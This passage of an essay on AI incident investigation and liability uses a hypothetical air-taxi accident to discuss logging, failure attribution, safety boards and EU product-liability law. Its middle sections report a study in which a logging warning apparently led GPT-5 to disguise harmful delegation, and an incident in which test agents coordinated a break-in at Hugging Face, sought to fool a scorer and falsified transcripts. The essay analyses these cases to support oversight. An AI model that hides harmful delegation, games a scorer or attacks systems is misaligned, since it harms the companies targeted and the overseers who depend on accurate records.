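The companies also have to decide who may read the full entries, and when. The simplest arrangement is to disclose them only after an incident. Each company keeps its own entries, gives the others the hashes, and promises to hand over the originals if something goes wrong. A company could then dispute whether an event counts as an incident, or discover that it has lost the data. A court can eventually order disclosure, but the same fault may injure someone else in the meantime. The contract should therefore use triggers that are hard to dispute, such as any injury or any landing at an unplanned site. The second trigger would also reveal near misses.

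A neutral custodian can hold encrypted copies of all the logs, which protects them against loss and self-serving deletion. But the companies have to pay for the custodian, agree on who can unlock the logs, and accept that one break-in could expose every company's logs. If each release required approval from two of the four companies, no single company could browse the logs or block an inquiry.

Selective disclosure uses cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that proves it has sufficient funds without showing its account balance. The air-taxi operator might similarly prove that its list showed vertiport 7 as open at 15:42, without disclosing the rest of the list. This works well for questions that the companies foresee, but investigators often don't know what to ask until they have read the log.

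For the air-taxi trip, I expect the best approach to be a combination in which each company keeps its original records, a custodian holds hashes and encrypted backups, and routine checks use selective disclosure. According to Nian and colleagues, researchers have yet to solve the problem of how several parties could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the complete record. After a serious accident, an independent investigator will therefore probably have to read the joined logs.

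### What the AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires only high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logged events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the systems after release, and follow their operation. Like the Act's oversight duties, this requirement will not apply before December 2027.

The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. The provider of a trip coordinator that counts as high-risk has to work out which events are relevant, and could probably meet the duty without recording most of the attribution tuple.

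Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the same minimum for deployers. According to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, the provider must also explain to the deployer how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and give the authorities access on request.

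The words "under their control" matter when several companies are involved. If the coordinator's LLM runs on the vendor's servers, some of the most informative records may be there. Without a contract, the trip company can't get those records, and its duties as a deployer don't cover them. The logging rules also don't entitle the air-taxi operator to see the trip company's log, or require the two companies to use the same trip number. Six months may be too short a time to keep logs, because an injured passenger can bring a claim much later. The companies should agree to keep safety records for longer and delete routine personal data sooner.

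### Whether agents behave differently when someone can trace them

A log might also prevent harm, if agents act more carefully when they know their actions will be traced. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 49 harmful tasks. A coordinating model received each task and could refuse it or pass it to a subordinate, which saw only the coordinator's instruction. In one version, the prompt warned the coordinator that the subordinate's actions would be logged and traced back to the coordinator, which would be held responsible for violations.

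With DeepSeek-V3.2 in both roles, the warning cut harmful delegation from 32 tasks (65.31%) to 3 (6.12%). The share of tasks the subordinate carried out in full fell from 77.55% to 22.45%.

GPT-5 responded differently. Before the warning, it had openly delegated harm in only one task. Afterwards, it refused fewer tasks and passed on more of them in a form that looked safe, and the share of tasks carried out in full rose from 36.73% to 53.06%. Ying and colleagues conclude that the warning led GPT-5 to disguise harmful delegation better. That is plausible, but the increase is eight tasks out of 49 and could be partly chance. They also used another LLM to judge the results and tried the warning on only two models, so newer coordinators may behave differently.

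Given the DeepSeek result, a warning is worth trying, provided the company tests it on the model it uses. The GPT-5 result is a reason to store the task the coordinator received next to the exact instruction it passed on. A disguised instruction may look harmless until someone compares it with the original task, and in the air-taxi service that task and the instruction's effects would be in different companies' logs.

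## Investigating a failure that crossed company boundaries

After the air taxi lands at the closed vertiport, someone has to produce a single explanation from the records of four companies. The order of the steps matters because an early step can destroy evidence that a later one needs.

### From containment to the principal

The first task is to prevent a repeat. Each company can stop only its own systems, so whoever discovers the problem has to tell the others what to stop. In the example, all the companies mark the vertiport as closed, and the trip company suspends its fallback for flights that have not yet left. Aircraft already in the air keep their landing software.

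Containing a model after a failure can obstruct the rest of the investigation. After agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. That made the model safer, but outside investigators could no longer run it to test their explanations. A company should keep an isolated copy that investigators can use.

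Next, each company preserves its records before anyone repairs anything. Besides the logs, investigators need the vertiport list as it stood at the time, the coordinator's prompt, the fallback rule and the exact version of the LLM, which the vendor might otherwise retire.

The investigators then use the shared identifiers to join the records into one timeline and mark the gaps. Nian and colleagues point out that a missing approval may mean either that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval.

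With the timeline in place, they work backwards from the injury and list every point at which a different action might have prevented it. These are the candidate decisive steps. A list of common faults helps to avoid overlooking any. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had experts examine 150 records of agent teams at work and distinguished 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

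- faults in the system's design, such as an agent that disobeys its role or doesn't know when to stop;
- misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification; and
- faulty verification, such as checking too little or checking incorrectly.

Investigators then test each candidate cause by replaying the events in a simulator with one step changed to see whether the accident still happens. An LLM can respond differently to the same input, so they must also replay the unchanged version several times. If the accident recurs in only half of the unchanged replays, then even a change that has no effect would be followed by four safe replays in a row one time in 16.

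Successfully replaying a decision does not show whether it was reasonable. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that many logs hold enough data to reproduce a decision but omit information needed to judge it, such as the conditions under which a person should have overridden it.

The last step is to follow the delegation chain from the agent to its principal. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records one agent's call to an outside service but not the agent that delegated the task to it. An investigation based on that log would stop at the agent that made the call and not reach the principal. However, if an unknown agent is still causing harm, investigators may have to find its principal first, because only the principal can switch it off.

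### Reconstructing the vertiport accident

Suppose the four companies hand over everything, and the joined timeline looks like this:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The air-taxi operator updates its vertiport list for the last time before the accident | Air-taxi operator |
| 15:05 | A notice that vertiport 7 has closed reaches the trip company, whose software files it without updating the list | Trip company |
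| 15:39:40 | The storm blocks the approach to the planned landing site | Air-taxi operator |
| 15:40:00 | The coordinator's LLM proposes vertiport 4, and the plan appears on the dashboard | Trip company and vendor |
| 15:41:20 | The controller finishes another request and opens the plan | Trip company |
| 15:42:00 | The two-minute limit expires, and the fallback requests vertiport 7, the nearest site on its list | Trip company |
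| 15:42:02 | The dispatch program finds vertiport 7 marked as open on its own list and accepts | Air-taxi operator |
| 15:49:00 | The landing injures the passenger | Air-taxi operator |

The request and its acceptance are only two seconds apart, but their order is certain because the acceptance cites the request.

The record of what each one received explains why the LLM avoided vertiport 7 and the fallback chose it. The LLM's input included the text of the closure notice, while the fallback reads only the list.

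The investigators replay the flight with one change at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The trip company's software applies the closure notice at 15:05 | The fallback chooses vertiport 4, and the aircraft lands safely |
| The controller approves the LLM's plan at 15:41:50 | The aircraft lands safely at vertiport 4 |
| The time limit is three minutes | Uncertain, because the controller would have had 100 seconds and nobody can replay a person |
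| A different LLM drafts the plan | No difference, because nobody approves the plan |
| The air-taxi operator updates its list at 15:30 | The dispatch program refuses, the fallback requests vertiport 4, and the aircraft lands safely |

The accident therefore would not have happened without two outdated lists and a late approval. The LLM had proposed a safe plan, so the model vendor probably did not contribute. In Cemri and colleagues' terms, the dispatch program's check was an incorrect verification. The unused closure notice resembles withheld information, although ordinary software, not an agent, failed to pass it on. Their taxonomy has no category for the late approval because it classifies the faults of agent teams, not of the people who supervise them.

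Investigators who trace each step to its principal will reach the trip company's operations manager, who owns the fallback and its time limit, and the data managers who own the two lists. The controller opened the plan 40 seconds before the limit expired. A review normally takes three minutes, so blaming the controller would mean expecting them to finish one in 40 seconds.

The result depends on having all the logs:

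| Log withheld | What the others establish | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|
| Air-taxi operator's | The trip company had the closure notice and still requested vertiport 7 | The trip company caused the accident; nobody knows whether the operator checked the site |
| Trip company's | A signed request named vertiport 7, and the operator accepted it using an old list | The operator failed to check properly, and the coordinator's LLM appears to have chosen the site |
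| Model vendor's | The whole sequence, since the trip company also stored the LLM's input and output | Unchanged |

In the first two rows, the company that shares its log looks worse than the one that withholds it. A company that expects this will hesitate to share its log first, so the contract should require a neutral custodian to release all the logs at the same time. Investigators should also record a missing log as a gap in the finding, not as evidence that its owner did nothing wrong.

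### When complete records are not enough

Missing records are the most obvious reason an investigation might fail. Solozobov calls this evidence fragmentation and lists it with two other problems, the diffusion of decisions and unclear responsibility. Solozobov argues that a system of fixed rules fills in five of the six parts of an ideal decision record almost automatically, while a system of agents does not reliably fill in any. The comparison is theoretical, but it fits the example, where the fallback is far easier to explain than the LLM's plan would be.

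Investigators who have every record can still disagree about which step was decisive. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose error makes the system fail. In the example, that definition points to the trip company's software at 15:05, or even to the operator's decision to update its list so rarely. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead choose the missed check if a later agent had the explicit job of catching the error, because the system could have recovered until then. Their rule points to the dispatch program at 15:42:02, but only if rejecting closed sites was its job.

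Investigators can therefore use the same timeline to hold either company responsible, and more data would not settle which one is. That depends on the contract between them, which is another reason to record proposing a site and rejecting an unsafe one as separate decisions with separate owners. An engineer who wants to prevent the next accident can fix both lists without resolving who was responsible.

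Sometimes no single step is decisive. In the earlier example, three companies each send three aircraft to a vertiport with six free pads. Suppose two of the aircraft collide while waiting. Changing the destination of any one flight still leaves eight aircraft for six pads, so replays that change one flight at a time implicate no company. Changing all three flights of any one company removes the overcrowding, so replays that change a whole company's flights implicate all three companies.

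To investigate such diffuse causation, as Reid and colleagues call it, investigators need to change several steps together. They should also test rules that nobody had adopted, such as reserving a pad before take-off. They might then find that each flight was reasonable but the federation lacked a rule. This is less satisfying than finding a culprit, but the companies would know what to change.

### How well software finds the cause

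The investigators in the example had eight events to consider. A real run may have thousands, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced the first widely used test, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems, in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. *A Mechanistic Study* explains that finding the agent is easier because an agent may act many times, so a method can pick the wrong action and still name the right agent.

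Who&When records agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of its failures cannot be attributed reliably from outputs alone. They built a new test, TraceElephant, from 220 failures in three systems. It includes full inputs, outputs and settings, and software that can rerun each case.

| Test and available information | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
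| Who&When (2025), best scores | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant (2026), full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| The same, with replay but without the task's correct answer | 60.6% | 27.6% |
| TraceElephant without inputs and settings, no replay | 54% | 17% |

The first row is based on different failures from the others, so comparing it with them does not measure progress over the year. The comparisons within TraceElephant are more informative. Removing the inputs and settings lowers accuracy by about 12 percentage points for the agent, but nearly halves it for the step. Replay, the most laborious part of the procedure, adds only three points for the step.

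Even under the most favourable conditions, the software picks the wrong step two times in three. Some of these errors may be choices that experts could reasonably disagree about. When Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled the failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Labels from people are also slow to collect. A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids them by starting with a successful run, inserting one error, and keeping the run only if it then fails. *ReCast* (2026) describes the resulting 12,326 failures, which come from 15 agent frameworks and include 18 kinds of error. The cause of each failure is known for certain, but each has only one inserted error. A method could do very well on this test and still fail on the vertiport accident, which needed three things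 to go wrong.

*DeFA* (2026) and *FALAT* (2026), which both use the dependencies between steps to guide their search, also report more lenient scores. *DeFA* reports accuracy within one and within three steps of the right one, and *FALAT* reports it within up to five. A near miss is useful to a developer, who can read the neighbouring steps, but it may be seriously misleading between companies. The fallback's request and the dispatch program's acceptance are adjacent steps that belong to different companies, so a result that is one step off could identify the wrong company.

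The failures in TraceElephant and Who&When also come from research systems working on questions, web searches and code, where no company had a reason to hide a log. For now, failure-attribution software can suggest possible causes for people to test, but they should not rely on its answer alone to decide which company has to explain an injury.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For several days, each company had part of the explanation and neither knew that the other had the rest.

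Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and knew in some detail what the intruder had done, but it did not know which model the agents used or who was running them. Its first attempts at analysis had failed because commercial models' safety filters treated the attack records as dangerous requests, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. Other companies would do well to choose and test such a model before they need it.

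OpenAI had received warnings but had not understood their importance. In its technical report, OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, an alert from a monitoring tool led responders to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using an internal software server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Another alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take the server offline, but the incident response leaders still did not recognise the significance of the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

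On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's responders to an outside account where agents had stored files, and on 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials there. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

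These matches connected the two companies' timelines and identified the agents' principal nine days after the compromise began. They served the same purpose as the shared identifiers that companies in a federation can agree on beforehand, but they existed only by luck. If the agents had left fewer traces, Hugging Face might have known exactly what happened without learning whom to ask about it.

Neither company's records alone explained why the agents attacked. OpenAI then invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI's first announcement had described an attempt to steal the solutions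 to the test. According to METR, the agents seemed to focus more on how the test was scored, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI's technical report still describes the motive mainly as finding solutions.

The attack also came from many agents rather than one. One found credentials, another confirmed that a method worked, and others coordinated the work. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined. Investigators looking for one faulty agent would have missed how the group formed.

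METR's findings changed when it received more records. It first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. One word kept appearing in them, and investigators thought it was the name of a project phase. After OpenAI provided a much larger set, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. METR also tested how complete the new set was by taking 100 random messages from the board and checking whether the transcripts included the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that they covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. Companies could use the same test on one another's logs.

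Several things remained uncertain:

- **The records themselves.** Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases that METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts also lacked some activity.
- **The analysis.** Three people had six days on site to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. It made errors, tended to adopt the attacking agents' point of view and might have misled them without their noticing.
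- **The causes in training.** METR could not run the main model. Its agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about \$400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about wording and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these limits makes them easier to trust. But METR is not fully independent, because it needs companies to invite it to investigate future incidents.

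### Whether AI needs an accident investigation board

In aviation, Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate every civil accident in the United States, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The board determines probable causes and recommends changes. Under international rules, the only purpose of such investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. US law bars the use of the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, though litigants can still use the underlying facts.

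Keeping the safety investigation separate from court proceedings gives people a reason to speak openly, and courts can still decide who is liable. After the mid-air collision at Überlingen, a Swiss court separately convicted four employees of the air navigation service of negligent homicide.

A safety board can also report that an accident had several causes, because it doesn't have to find a culprit. In 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* describes the probable cause as a combination of a helicopter route too close to a runway, an overloaded control tower and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about instrument errors. The board made 50 recommendations to several organisations, and an investigation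 of the overcrowded vertiport would need to produce the same kind of result.

AI incidents have no comparable arrangement. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government testers and the companies involved, although several jurisdictions already require reports. Officials in California, which later sued OpenAI, said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

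METR has called for independent investigations of the most serious incidents, including what drove the agents and how training produced it, The Decoder reported. In an open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), Public Citizen asked Congress to investigate and to consider independent oversight. In October, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) adds that three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents. A bipartisan bill reported in November would go further and create a review board for cybersecurity and AI, according to DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026).

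Much would depend on the board's independence. The US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a major intrusion into telecoms networks.

Aviation also shows that having investigators does not guarantee results. *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* (Ryan, 2026) reports industry groups' complaints that delays in final reports hold back safety improvements. *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (Claims Journal, 2026) likewise says too few reports are published to produce helpful recommendations. An AI board could do worse, because agents fail far more often than airliners crash, and a report that takes two years may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

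Voluntary investigations are still not sufficient, although these are good reasons to limit what a board investigates. The case for a board is strongest when an incident crosses company boundaries, because no participant can make the others hand over their records. The board could investigate when somebody is seriously hurt, when agents break into another organisation's systems, or when companies publish conflicting accounts. It would need the power to make companies preserve models and logs within hours, to question staff, to choose its own scope and to publish without the companies' approval. Its conclusions could stay out of court, as long as the people harmed could still get the original records.

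National air-accident investigators already handle injuries during flights, so the air-taxi accident would not need a new board. The investigators know how to examine an aircraft and a control room, but they would also need staff who can replay an LLM's decision and the right to obtain the trip company's prompts and the vendor's model, because the most important evidence might belong to companies that have never operated an aircraft.

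## Who owes compensation to the person harmed

An investigation can explain why the air taxi landed at vertiport 7, but to recover the cost of hospital treatment, the passenger needs a legal ground for a claim and a company to bring it against. The main grounds are breach of contract, negligence, a company's responsibility for those who act for it, and a defective product. The same facts can support several of these grounds, and each can be used against a different set of companies.

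### The contract for the trip

The passenger bought the journey from the trip company. To succeed in a contract claim, the passenger must prove what the company promised, that it broke the promise, and that this caused a loss. If the company promised to carry the passenger safely, it hardly matters which program made the mistake.

The company will therefore probably deny making the promise. Its terms may describe it as a booking service and make each fleet responsible for its own part of the trip. The passenger would then need to show that they had a contract with the air-taxi operator, perhaps one the app created at booking.

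An LLM complicates this when it adds to the terms during the trip. For example, the coordinator might tell the passenger that it checks every vertiport before landing, a promise the company's lawyers never approved. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal awarded damages to a customer who had relied on the chatbot's wrong advice about fares, but for negligent misrepresentation rather than breach of contract.

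Airline passengers have a stronger claim than most. Under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights, an airline must compensate a passenger injured in an accident on board without proof of fault, up to a limit of roughly \$200,000. It is also liable above that limit unless it proves that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame. EU law applies the same rules to domestic flights by airlines with an EU operating licence. If the air-taxi operator has that licence, this is probably the passenger's simplest claim, because it doesn't require anyone to explain the vertiport list or the language model. The treaty largely replaces other claims against the airline, but the passenger can still sue the trip company or a manufacturer.

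### Negligence

The passenger can sue any company whose carelessness injured them for negligence, whether or not they had a contract with it. They usually have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and thereby caused a foreseeable injury. The joined timeline and the replays make this fairly easy, because they show that both companies relied on outdated lists and that correcting either list would have prevented the landing.

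The passenger would find it harder to claim compensation if the LLM had chosen the closed site. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) starts from the problem that AI produces outcomes its developers and deployers can't fully anticipate. A bad output doesn't by itself prove that anyone was careless, so the passenger would have to find a human decision behind it, such as choosing an unsuitable model, testing it too little or giving it too much authority.

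Suppose the vendor shows that its model interpreted closure notices correctly in 9,990 of 10,000 tests. One error in a thousand may be good for a language model but still too many for choosing where to land. But that reflects badly on the trip company, which could have used ordinary software to check every proposed site against the notices. A negligence claim over an LLM's mistake will therefore often depend on the lack of such a check, which is much easier to explain to a judge than the model itself.

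*Agentic AI Part II*, by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, suggests that negligence may become the main basis for product claims over AI because courts can adapt it to the facts. They could ask whether a company chose its vendor with reasonable care, or whether the vendor warned its customers about foreseeable risks. The disadvantage for the passenger is that each case may need its own expensive experts.

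### Employees, agents and software

An employer generally has to pay for injuries that its employees carelessly cause at work. If the controller had been careless, the passenger could claim from the trip company. But the controller had only 40 seconds to assess the plan, so there is little carelessness on which to base a claim. The passenger has a more promising claim based on the decisions of the managers who set the time limit and neglected the lists.

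The air-taxi operator is an independent business, not the trip company's employee. A company usually doesn't have to pay for harm caused by a contractor's carelessness, although courts recognise exceptions for some safety duties that the company can't delegate.

The coordinator is an "agent" only in the engineering sense. In American law, agency is a relationship between two persons, in which one agrees to act for the other and under the other's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A program can't agree to anything, own money or pay damages, so a company can't send the passenger to sue the software. The trip company also isn't automatically liable for the coordinator's mistakes as it would be for an employee's, because there is no employee whose negligence the law could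 attribute to the company.

Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that employer-type liability breaks down when a delegation chain crosses company boundaries, because nobody can identify a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions. But the doctrine doesn't require specific authorisation, and employers often pay for acts they never authorised and even for some they prohibited. Assigning liability is still difficult in practice because, when the coordinator's request reaches the dispatch program, each company can argue that the other's software took the harmful step.

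Although software can't be a legal agent, the company that sells it can. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that the employers had delegated their hiring decisions to Workday, making it their agent under anti-discrimination laws. In 2025 the judge allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of a nationwide group. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

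An injured passenger might cite *Mobley v. Workday* to argue that a vendor whose model makes a company's decisions shares that company's duties. The analogy is weak because the employment discrimination laws in *Mobley* expressly cover an employer's agents, whereas an injury claim depends on ordinary negligence and product law. It is also harder to apply to a vendor that supplies a general-purpose LLM and never learns of the trip.

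### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturer was careful. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date clarified by a correction in May 2026. Its 1985 predecessor still covers older products, so one accident could fall under both directives if it involved an aircraft from 2025 and a coordinator from 2027. A product counts as new after a substantial modification, which can be a software update.

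Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the aircraft or in the cloud. The recitals, in which the European Union explains the directive's aims, exclude information. It is therefore unclear whether the outdated vertiport list counts as part of a product. A list of names looks like information, but the recitals also treat the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a "related service", which counts as a component of the product if the manufacturer controls it. A live feed of open vertiports seems much closer to the traffic data. The passenger can also avoid the question by arguing that software is defective if it accepts a list without checking its age.

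The trip is a service, and the directive doesn't cover services as such. But its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use or has somebody else make it. So a trip company that built or commissioned its coordinator appears to be a manufacturer even though it never sold a copy, as does the air-taxi operator with its dispatch program. A company that only runs finished software from a supplier is not a manufacturer unless it presents the software as its own or substantially modifies it. These rules resemble the AI Act's roles for providers and deployers, but a company has to check its role under each law separately.

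The LLM is a component of the coordinator. If a defect in the model made the coordinator defective, the passenger can sue both the vendor and the trip company. The vendor is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the coordinator's design or from the trip company's instructions. If the vendor is outside the EU, the passenger can also claim from its importer or authorised representative.

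A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how other connected products will foreseeably affect it. The trip company should have foreseen that its coordinator would work with another company's dispatch program, so it can't defend the coordinator by arguing that it is safe on its own. Warnings alone don't make a dangerous product safe. The recitals also state that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. This largely removes Matthias's responsibility gap as a legal problem for manufacturers, though it doesn't settle whether they are morally to blame.

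### Defects that appear later

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. This defence fails for software while the manufacturer still controls it, for example through the ability to supply updates. The manufacturer is then liable for a faulty update and for failing to supply one needed for safety, although the directive itself doesn't require anyone to provide updates.

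A vendor that replaces the model behind the coordinator is in this position, and so is the trip company if it controls the coordinator and never connects the closure notices to the fallback's list. Issuing an improved version after the accident doesn't by itself prove the old one was defective, so the companies can repair their software without conceding the case.

A manufacturer can also avoid liability if the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. Its value to an LLM vendor would depend on how broadly a court describes the defect. People in the field know that LLMs sometimes misread documents, but perhaps nobody knew that a particular model misreads notices with the closing time in a footnote. The broader description favours the passenger, and it seems more sensible, because a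 manufacturer that knows about a type of error can guard against it without predicting each instance.

### Evidence and presumptions

The passenger still has to prove the defect, the injury and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the passenger presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose its relevant evidence. A medical report and proof that the aircraft landed at a closed site would probably be enough. The court can require the trip company to present its evidence clearly rather than hand over millions of log entries. The court must also limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

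A defendant that doesn't comply faces a presumption that its product was defective. This counters the advantage a company might gain by withholding its log, but it applies only to companies the passenger has sued. The recitals leave disclosure by third parties to national law, so a passenger who sues only the trip company may be unable to obtain the air-taxi operator's log. That is a reason to sue every company that might be liable, although suing the wrong one can be expensive in countries where the loser pays the winner's legal costs.

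The duty also covers only evidence that still exists. The passenger has three years to start a claim after learning of the injury, the defect and the liable company, with a general limit of ten years after the product reached the market. But the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months. A passenger should therefore immediately ask all the companies to preserve their records, before deciding whether to sue.

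The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. One example in the recitals is a product without the logging function that the law requires. The court presumes causation when the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect.

The presumption that matters most for AI applies when a case remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The passenger then only has to show that a defect, or its connection to the injury, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of difficulty and don't require the claimant to explain how an AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

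The passenger would hardly need this help for the accident as it happened, because the fallback is a simple rule. The help would matter much more if the LLM had chosen vertiport 7. Courts still have to decide what "excessive" and "likely" mean. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions. Participants at a Brussels roundtable in March 2026 feared more litigation if countries implement the directive differently.

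### Losses and countries that the directive misses

The directive entitles people to compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data that they don't use professionally. The passenger can recover medical costs and lost income from the injury, and money for pain if national law allows it. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms.

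The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. If another passenger landed safely after a diversion but missed a meeting and lost a contract, that passenger would have no claim. Neither would a business such as PocketOS, because its lost database was used for professional purposes. Discrimination and privacy violations don't trigger liability by themselves either, so a European counterpart of Mobley would have to rely on other laws. This is a serious limit for harm caused by software agents, which are more likely to cause financial loss than physical injury.

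When several manufacturers are liable, the passenger can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. A third party's contribution to the accident doesn't reduce the payment, but the passenger's own fault can. The trip company might point out that the passenger's assistant program accepted the longer flight. However, the directive lets a defendant rely on the fault of a person for whom the claimant is responsible, and a program is not a person. The trip company would have to argue that the passenger was careless to use such an assistant. That argument is weak because accepting a longer flight is hardly careless, even though the passenger ended up at a closed vertiport.

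All of this requires national legislation. A directive binds governments, so people generally can't rely on it against a company until their country has passed a law. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and member states have moved at very different speeds:

- Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, as Faegre Drinker reports.
- In June 2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that about a third of member states had published draft bills.
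- Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).
- Austria's parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, wrote Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

A passenger injured in Vienna may therefore have a weaker claim than one injured in Munich, at least for a while. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and a passenger who lost compensation because of Austria's delay might be able to claim damages from the state.

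### The dispute over AI liability rules in Europe

The new directive doesn't cover a company that carelessly operates someone else's software. If the air-taxi operator bought its dispatch program and then neglected the list, the passenger has to claim under carrier liability or ordinary negligence, following that country's rules of evidence.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with such claims by making negligence easier to prove when AI was involved. The Commission proposed it in 2022. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The passenger would still have had to prove the fault itself. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of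 a drive to simplify EU law.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents revived the argument, which the European Parliament debated on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the proposal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable, and wanted a new act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation.

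In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reported from a summit in Dublin that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also maintained that the AI Act is sufficient for autonomous agents. Some members of the centre-right are less satisfied with the law. Jahangir's guest Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, named Axel Voss among the members of Parliament who see gaps in it.

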